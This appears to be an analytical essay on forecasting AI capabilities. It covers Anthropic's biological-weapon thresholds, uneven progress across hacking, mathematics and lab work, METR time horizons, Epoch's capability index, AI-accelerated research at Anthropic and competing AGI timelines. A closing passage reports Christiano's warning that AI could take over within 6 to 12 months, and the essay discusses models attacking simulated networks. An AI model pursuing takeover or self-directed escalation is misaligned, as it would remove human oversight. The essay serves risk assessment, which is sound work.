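Searching existing data has gone much faster. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how 950 of Anthropic's AI agents searched a huge database of DNA sequences for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 enzymes of one type. Anthropic says this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. One agent noticed an unusual repeating pattern next to the gene for one of the enzymes. A scientist in Copenhagen says his unpublished work describes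 the same finding. The researchers haven't determined what the sequences do, and the experiments that would show whether the finding is useful still have to be done.

### Thresholds for biological weapons

Anthropic's policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. According to *CB Threat Models*, a third-party summary, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make and use known weapons with catastrophic potential. A model reaches CB-2 if a well-resourced team could use it in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed to design new weapons.

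In 2025, under an earlier version of its policy, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave the kind of help with biological weapons that called for stricter safeguards (Anthropic, *System card*, 2025). In July 2026, it treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. It later treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as CB-1 too and gave it the same protections.

Anthropic's decision to treat newer models as CB-1 is compatible with the laboratory trial, which tested older models and found no clear benefit for people with basic training. Treating a model as CB-1 means applying safeguards as though it had the ability. A developer that waited for a significant trial result would release several generations of models before it knew whether they had the ability. The decision is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't establish when the ability arrived.

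The definition of a threshold can change too. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a third-party record of changes to company policies, notes that CB-2 previously covered helping moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised wording requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but on its face the new wording sets a higher bar, so a model that falls short of it might have met the old one.

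Testing for CB-2 is also slow, because it relies heavily on human experts. MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's judgement that Claude Mythos 5.1 had not crossed the threshold, points to this reliance and says the newest automated test it knew of dated from May 2026.

### Why the domains differ

Several explanations for the uneven pace are plausible, and they overlap. The judgements in this table are rough.

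| Competence | Relevant text | Fast automatic check | Physical skill | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | Plentiful | Yes | No | Near zero to frequent success, 2025–26 |
| Mathematics with definite answers | Plentiful | Yes | No | 5% to 97.6%, 2025–26 |
| Written virology troubleshooting | Specialist | Only against an expert's answer | No | Above most experts by early 2025 |
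| Designing experiments in simulated laboratories | Specialist | Partly | No | Below 50 out of 100 in late 2026 |
| Laboratory work by beginners | Specialist | No | Yes | No clear benefit from mid-2025 models |

The amount of text available on a subject doesn't fully explain the order in which these competences arrived. There is much more text about programming than about virology, yet models outscored most virologists on written questions before they could complete a single expert-level hacking challenge. The comparison is loose, because "expert" may mean different things in the two tests. Some text on a subject is clearly necessary, though, since the models trained on filtered data did poorly on biology questions.

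Automatic checking fits the timing better. The fastest progress in hacking and mathematics came after late 2024, when developers began using reinforcement learning heavily on tasks that a program can score. AISI's longer-running comparison gave every model the same limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, so its trend isn't simply the result of letting newer models work for longer. But hacking and mathematics have plenty of both automatic checks and text, so the timing doesn't separate their effects. A good test would be a domain with fast checks and very little text. The logic puzzles in NVIDIA's training set come close, and performance improved most on them, but that result comes from one small model.

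*TwinLab-Bench* could provide another test. A simulated laboratory can score an experiment without physical lab work, so developers could use simulations like it for practice. If models then improved at experimental design as quickly as they did at hacking, and not only on the simulations they had practised on, a lack of automatic checks would look like the main reason for the earlier slowness.

The way skills build on one another helps explain why success can arrive suddenly, but not why it arrived in one domain before another. Network attacks and laboratory procedures both involve long chains of steps. The difference in timing may come from how long it takes to recover from a mistake. A program that fails to get into a system can often try again within minutes, while a beginner who contaminates a dish of cells may lose days.

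Tacit knowledge, know-how that people rarely write down, is the most popular explanation for slow progress in the laboratory. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, distinguish three kinds: judgement that experts could write down but usually don't, physical skill such as a steady hand with a pipette, and knowledge that belongs to a group of people who have learned to work together.

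A language model should learn unwritten judgement more easily than physical skill. Judgement that usually goes unwritten but occasionally appears in a forum post or a thesis is only rare in text, so a larger model or better-chosen text may be enough to learn it. The high virology scores suggest that models have already learned much of it. A physical skill may barely appear in text, and even a model that could describe it perfectly would still have to teach it to a person. That may be why participants in the laboratory trial, with or without models, rated YouTube as their most helpful source.

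But the trial also gives reasons to doubt that physical skill was the main barrier. More than half of the participants without models managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy, skills people usually learn from a mentor. Many of the failures that Rodriguez and colleagues traced began with a choice that a person could have made correctly at a computer.

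Jia and colleagues go further and argue that basic laboratory skills are a weak barrier because most people could learn them within weeks. They point to the many students who learn these skills every year, but most of those students have teachers and working equipment, so their success is weaker evidence about a person working alone. Jia and colleagues accept that expert judgement, such as diagnosing a failure nobody has documented, can take years to acquire. The experimental-design results suggest that models are also weak at this kind of judgement.

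Hacking and biology were tested differently. AISI measured models acting alone, while the laboratory trial measured beginners who had to ask a model for help, understand the answer and carry it out. A trial in which beginners used models to attack a network would be a closer comparison, and it might show a smaller gap between the two domains.

So the evidence rules out the simplest versions of two explanations: that a shortage of text determines the order in which competences arrive, and that a lack of physical skill alone explains the failures in the laboratory. Automatic checking is a good guess for what caused the rapid gains in hacking and mathematics, but nobody has isolated its effect.

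### When the ability comes before the test

All these dates are dates of measurement, and a competence may have arrived earlier. A model may have an ability for months before anyone finds the prompt, tools or computing budget that brings it out.

There is good evidence of this in cyber security. GPT-5.5 didn't reliably solve one of the six longest tasks under AISI's token limit, but solved it on every attempt without the limit. On the simulated networks, models were still improving at 100 million tokens, the most AISI allowed. Newer models gained more from larger budgets than older ones, so a fixed low limit probably makes recent progress look slower than it was.

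Better elicitation can't explain all the progress, though. AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same 100-million-token budget on the 32-step network, and Opus 4.6 completed six fewer steps on average. Researchers would have to rerun old models with today's tools to find out how much earlier an ability could have appeared.

The laboratory trial partly measured how well people could get help from the models. Of the participants with access to models, 40% never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that mid-2025 models performed much worse with poorly written prompts than 2026 models do. An expert might therefore have got better advice from the same models. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so extra use alone wouldn't have been enough.

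When a dangerous ability counts as having arrived depends on the threat. One skilled attacker who gets the most out of a model can do serious damage by hacking, so the relevant date is when the best-equipped user could first have succeeded. With biological weapons, the fear is that beginners could make them, so an ability that only experts can draw out of a model does not yet count.

The measured date of a competence's arrival can also be too early, for instance when test questions have leaked into the training data. After Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known software flaws, OpenAI worried about leaked questions and built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed more recently. Astra still did much better than its predecessor on the new set. Dates from the virology tests may also be too early, because answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than rescuing the experiment.

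Results also take longer to publish in biology than in cyber security, which makes progress in biology look slower than it is. AISI published its results on Mythos Preview in the same month that Anthropic announced the model. The laboratory trial ended in August 2025, but its results came out in February 2026. At a doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of hacking task that models could complete would have grown by a factor of about 2.4 in those six months.

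## How do forecasters turn learning trends into dates?

To turn a growth rate into a date, a forecaster has to decide what level of the measure corresponds to the ability being forecast and whether growth will continue at the same rate. Well-informed forecasters answer these questions so differently that their dates for similar milestones are more than twenty years apart.

### Task horizons

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, records how long they take, and has AI models attempt the same tasks. For each model, it fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes. In formula form, the curve is

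chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *k* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In spring 2026, METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Its 80% horizon was about 4 hours, according to Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. A fourfold gap means that *k* is about 1, so the odds of success are roughly *h* divided by *t*.

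| Required success rate | Longest task for a model with a 16-hour horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% | 4 hours |
| 90% | 1 hour 47 minutes |
| 99% | 10 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1 minute |

Only the first two rows come from measurements. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring a 99% horizon accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

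When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, the longest horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) refitted the trend with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was still about 196 days over the full series, but only 131 days on data since 2023 and 89 days on data since 2024. Later estimates by AISI, Anthropic and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, were all close to four months, but they are not independent of each other because they seem to rely largely on METR's measurements.

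Forecast dates depend on the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes. A month of full-time work, about 160 hours, is 30 times as long, so reaching it takes 4.9 doublings. Reaching a year of work, about 2,000 hours, takes 8.6 doublings.

| Doubling time | Month-long tasks | Year-long tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | February 2027 | December 2027 |
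| 4 months | July 2027 | October 2028 |
| 196 days | July 2028 | Mid-2030 |

Two fits to METR's data therefore give dates for year-long tasks that differ by two and a half years. Uncertainty about the starting point matters less, because METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.5, from 170 to 729 minutes, extends about one doubling either side of the estimate.

The seven-month trend has been too slow since 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. From there, a seven-month doubling time predicts about 3 hours for early February 2026, a four-month one predicts 7 hours, and an 89-day one predicts 15. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. That interval is consistent with both of the faster rates, so it doesn't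 show which is more accurate. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. About a month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that her predictions for software engineering already seemed much too conservative.

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the model couldn't do. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with these tasks.

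METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models are weaker at work that needs judgement. Models also designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none useful.

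### What a steady doubling assumes

If a model makes mistakes at a constant rate per hour of work, and any mistake ruins the task, then halving that rate doubles the horizon. Halving it at regular intervals would make the horizon grow exponentially. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025), who introduced the measure, attributed its growth mainly to greater reliability and better recovery from mistakes.

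But random mistakes can't be the whole explanation. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each attempt, six attempts would all give the same result on only about 3% of tasks. The tasks it always failed probably needed particular skills that it lacked. How long a model takes to learn such a skill depends on how rare the skill is, what it builds on and whether developers train it. None of these has a fixed relation to how long the task takes a person.

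Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so extending a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4o, released in 2024, had a horizon of less than 10 minutes, so some of the apparent acceleration since then may come from models passing through this easier range. If so, the 89-day figure is a poor guide to growth at longer task lengths.

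Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that the graph shows almost nothing of substance, because the tasks are contrived and the human times come from a small, biased sample. That seems too strong. If every human time were double its true value, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged, so any forecast date would be one doubling time later. The criticism is more serious if the error grows with task length, and METR's January data include only five human-timed tasks above eight hours, too few to rule that out.

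### From the benchmark to the office

METR's tasks are self-contained, and a program can score them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR notes that models do worse on messier tasks, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. METR's earlier *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used less robust data to compare areas such as self-driving and computer use. It found that horizons in these areas followed similar exponential trends but differed in length.

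Naam uses figures from inside AI companies to calculate that, at 80% reliability, models can do real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The second figure includes his adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons inferred from benchmarks are 33 to 41 times longer. If the four-month doubling held for real work too, a 33-fold error would delay a forecast by about 20 months. Naam argues that the doubling doesn't hold for real work, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend.

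At lower success rates, the same company's data look less bleak. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report from the Russian technology site iXBT, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of 4 to 8 hours, their success rate rose from 13% to 35%, a 3.6-fold increase in the odds of success. If odds rise in proportion to the horizon, as in the first table, the horizon doubled nearly twice in about seven months.

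In real work, though, success rates seem to fall more slowly as tasks get longer. A line through the two latest success rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes, an eightfold gap, compared with METR's fourfold. This estimate is crude, partly because staff may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. But a slower decline would explain how agents could improve quickly at long tasks and still be unreliable on short ones.

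### One score from many tests

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from many benchmarks. Its statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and chooses them so that the formula below matches the observed scores as closely as possible:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

The value *a* measures how sharply a benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Harder benchmarks can extend the scale once models have solved the old ones, so the index is less likely than a single test to hit a ceiling.

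GPT-5 scored 150 on the index in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates growth at about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice the earlier rate, and a September 2026 update estimates it at 14. According to the iXBT report, OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

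The index shows how fast models are improving, but it can't by itself show when they will be able to do a job, because no particular score corresponds to that ability. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 to 15 points a year, that again implies a doubling about every four months, but forecasters who use this rule still face all the problems of converting horizons into jobs.

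Using a single score also assumes that abilities mostly rise together. That is reasonable for an average, and it helps explain why the index is so steady, but a model can have a high score and still lack a skill a job needs. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), Epoch AI tested six models on its own staff's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

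### Has progress at Anthropic doubled?

On 5 November 2026, METR published the results of 11 weeks inside Anthropic, which strongly influenced later forecasts. On Anthropic's own version of ECI, its models' scores rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year since, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report. METR estimated that growth had become 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

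Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR, after considering other evidence, concluded that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as before, but could be between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. METR was confident that faster growth in computing wasn't the cause. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Luisa Rodriguez says that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but couldn't explain why it lasted. METR guessed that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI.

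Outsiders can't check that guess because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. METR acknowledged that the index covers easily checked tasks and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam adds that much of the acceleration in Anthropic's public models came from catching up with competitors.

METR has also begun to measure directly how much AI speeds up research. In the pilot for its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using one of two Anthropic models. Those using the newer model, Fable 5, needed only about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. Random assignment makes this better evidence than asking staff how productive they feel. But the pilot tested only one task, and its result was easy to measure. Models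 have improved fastest on tasks of that kind.

### Models of AI that speeds up AI

The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI increasingly automates its own development. Its forecasting model estimates "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and how much of it is needed to automate coding and then research. In the model, effective compute grows faster as AI takes over more of the research.

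The model originally used METR's horizons to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder would need. In April 2026, the group estimated that the horizon was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months. But in August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows how long a horizon would be enough, or whether any finite horizon would be. Forecasters also disagree about whether doublings will get faster. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, and a small change to the 10% can move that date by years.

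The August update therefore added two measures, AI companies' revenue and "coding uplift", which is how much faster engineers work with AI. The group's preferred method extrapolates uplift minus 1. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast with AI as without it, and the extra 0.5 doubles every six months, in a year they will work three times as fast as they would without AI.

The forecasts changed sharply between August and November. In August, Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. The group defines this as an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human research team. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought such an AI was likely in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed development much. They also gave a 35%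 to 65% chance that AI would be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

| Method in the November update | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs with the estimated current speed-up | February 2027 |
| Linear growth in research taste, the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in how much each index point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
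| Trend in how much of Anthropic's research AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Trend in self-reported productivity | Mid-2028 |

The agreement between methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of them depend on Anthropic's data. Self-reports are especially weak evidence. METR gave very little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the latest model made them about 12 times as productive.

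The model also failed an important test by underestimating how soon AI would speed up progress. METR's estimates imply that AI alone is making Anthropic's progress about 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or 1.7, times as fast as before. In August, even Kokotajlo's version had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Lifland and colleagues couldn't firmly establish why it was wrong. The error is a reason to expect faster progress, but also to trust the new dates less, since they come partly from the same model. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that such a researcher could well arrive in 2027 but puts the chance below 50%.

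The forecast dates depend heavily on whether research taste will improve as steadily as checkable skills have. METR's finding that none of the AI-designed evaluations was useful gives some reason to doubt that it will. OpenAI's researchers also told the company that people came up with most of the key ideas behind its latest models, although one said that its coding agent Codex had suggested important ones.

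### What panels expect

The Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, for their estimates. This method doesn't depend on any one theory of learning, but the reasoning behind the combined answer is hard to inspect.

*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports that the median expert put artificial general intelligence (AGI) at 2050 and the median superforecaster at 2047. The definition required AI to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The dates also assumed that AGI would arrive before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Combining the experts' two medians gives only about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050.

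Different definitions explain little of the disagreement between the panel and the AI Futures Project, because the project's milestone, AI that can automate all white-collar work, is about as demanding as the panel's. But the panel answered in April and May, before METR's investigation of Anthropic, so its members might give earlier dates now.

Forecasting panels have a mixed record on recent progress. According to the institute, recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert substantially underestimates progress. But in the biology trial, a different group of experts and forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help beginners in the laboratory. If both patterns continue, panels will predict dates that are too late for checkable skills and too early for hands-on or messy work.

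### Each extra nine of reliability

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving research, expects AGI to take about another decade. He points out that self-driving cars gave impressive demonstrations long before they were safe enough to sell. In his experience, each extra "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, takes about as much work as the one before.

On METR's curve with *k* equal to 1, each additional nine of reliability on tasks of a given length requires a horizon about ten times as long. That takes 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month rate and nearly two years at the long-run rate. To complete an eight-hour task 99.9% of the time, a model would need a 50% horizon of about 8,000 hours. Starting from 16 hours in spring 2026, models would reach that in about three years at the faster rate and nearly five at the slower. The flatter curve at OpenAI suggests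 that reaching the same reliability on real work could take longer.

Many jobs don't need such reliability, because someone can check the result or run the task again. A research agent whose experiments fail half the time may still be useful if the failures are obvious and do little harm. Karpathy's argument is therefore strongest where a single error does serious harm or is hard to notice, as in driving or surgery. It gives less reason to expect a long wait for AI that speeds up software research.

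### Slowing returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects progress to slow noticeably from 2027. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, he said that AGI could easily be more than a decade away and that AI improving itself probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

The cost of scaling up reinforcement learning (RL) is one reason to expect a slowdown. If RL takes up 1% of a training budget, a company can do ten times as much for 9% more money. Once RL takes up half the budget, the same increase makes the whole run 5.5 times as expensive. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on METR's January figures, predicts on similar grounds that the fast trend will slow in 2026 or 2027. RL also yields less information per unit of computing as attempts get longer.

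Data through late 2026 show no such slowdown. Epoch AI's index was still on trend in September, and METR found no strong evidence of bottlenecks that would stop progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months, though it had little confidence in that conclusion. Better algorithms could offset the rising cost of computing if AI is finding them fast enough. But Ord's prediction is mainly about 2027 and later, so it remains untested.

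### What text leaves out

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, told the French outlet *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models are not a viable path to human-level intelligence. In his view, people and animals learn how the world behaves mainly by seeing and acting, and text captures little of that knowledge. A system that predicts words may therefore lack the model of the world it needs to plan its actions.

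The evidence on how neural networks learn partly supports LeCun, because text rarely records physical skills. But language models now also learn from images and from the results of their own actions, and work on a computer requires little physical skill. Even if LeCun is right that language models won't reach human-level intelligence, they could still automate most AI research. Those systems might then develop the different kind of system he thinks is necessary.

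### Inventing new concepts

The mathematician Tsvi Benson-Tilsen raised a different doubt in *Views on when AGI comes and on strategy to reduce existential risk* (2023). He argues that current systems can recombine the concepts in their training data but don't form deep new ones. He defines AGI as something that could affect the world as people have, by developing methods of discovery and then using them to discover much more. He thinks it isn't very likely to come very soon, and wants some people to prepare for it arriving in 20 or 50 years.

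Training rewards using existing concepts more directly than inventing new ones. A model trained on biology books written before Darwin could predict them very well without the idea of natural selection, because those books didn't use it. People invented such ideas to explain the world rather than to predict existing text.

A commenter on the post *Views on when AGI comes* replies that powerful new concepts are rare and spread slowly. Skilful use of existing concepts might therefore be enough for AI to improve itself and become far more capable than people. AlphaZero is another partial counterexample, since it developed concepts that had no human name while searching for better play. But a chess game gives a clear result within hours, while a new scientific idea can take years to prove useful. The doubt therefore applies most strongly to research whose success is slow or hard to judge, which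 is also where METR found models weakest.

### Smooth or abrupt?

An older dispute is about how much warning people will get, whenever the date is. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2018 that before a system does something extremely well, an earlier one will usually do it slightly less well, and will already have large effects. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought AI could cross a threshold and improve very rapidly before it had transformed the economy. He pointed to human evolution, in which fairly small changes to our ancestors' brains eventually led to science and cities.

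In 2021, Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky compared forecasts on whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance at 8%, and Yudkowsky at 16% or more. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-level scores. These results count slightly in Yudkowsky's favour, but they are mainly evidence about the speed of progress, since fast improvement can still be gradual.

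The experiments on learning suggest that Christiano and Yudkowsky were each right about a different quantity. Average loss and broad indices change smoothly, which fits Christiano's view, while a single composite skill can appear quickly, which is closer to Yudkowsky's. Such a skill would make AI progress as a whole abrupt only if it sped up the learning of many others, and skill at AI research is the obvious candidate.

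Anthropic's scores might show this beginning, but they can be interpreted in other ways. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a forum user fits them about as well with one jump at the Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones. A single jump would bring forecast dates forward once, while a steeper slope would keep bringing them forward. Scores from a few more models should show which is happening.

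Smooth progress can still be fast. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano himself predicted in November 2026 that progress would be very rapid and that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, and he called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. Even if the length of tasks that models can do doubled steadily every four months, models would go from day-long tasks to month-long ones in about a year and a half.
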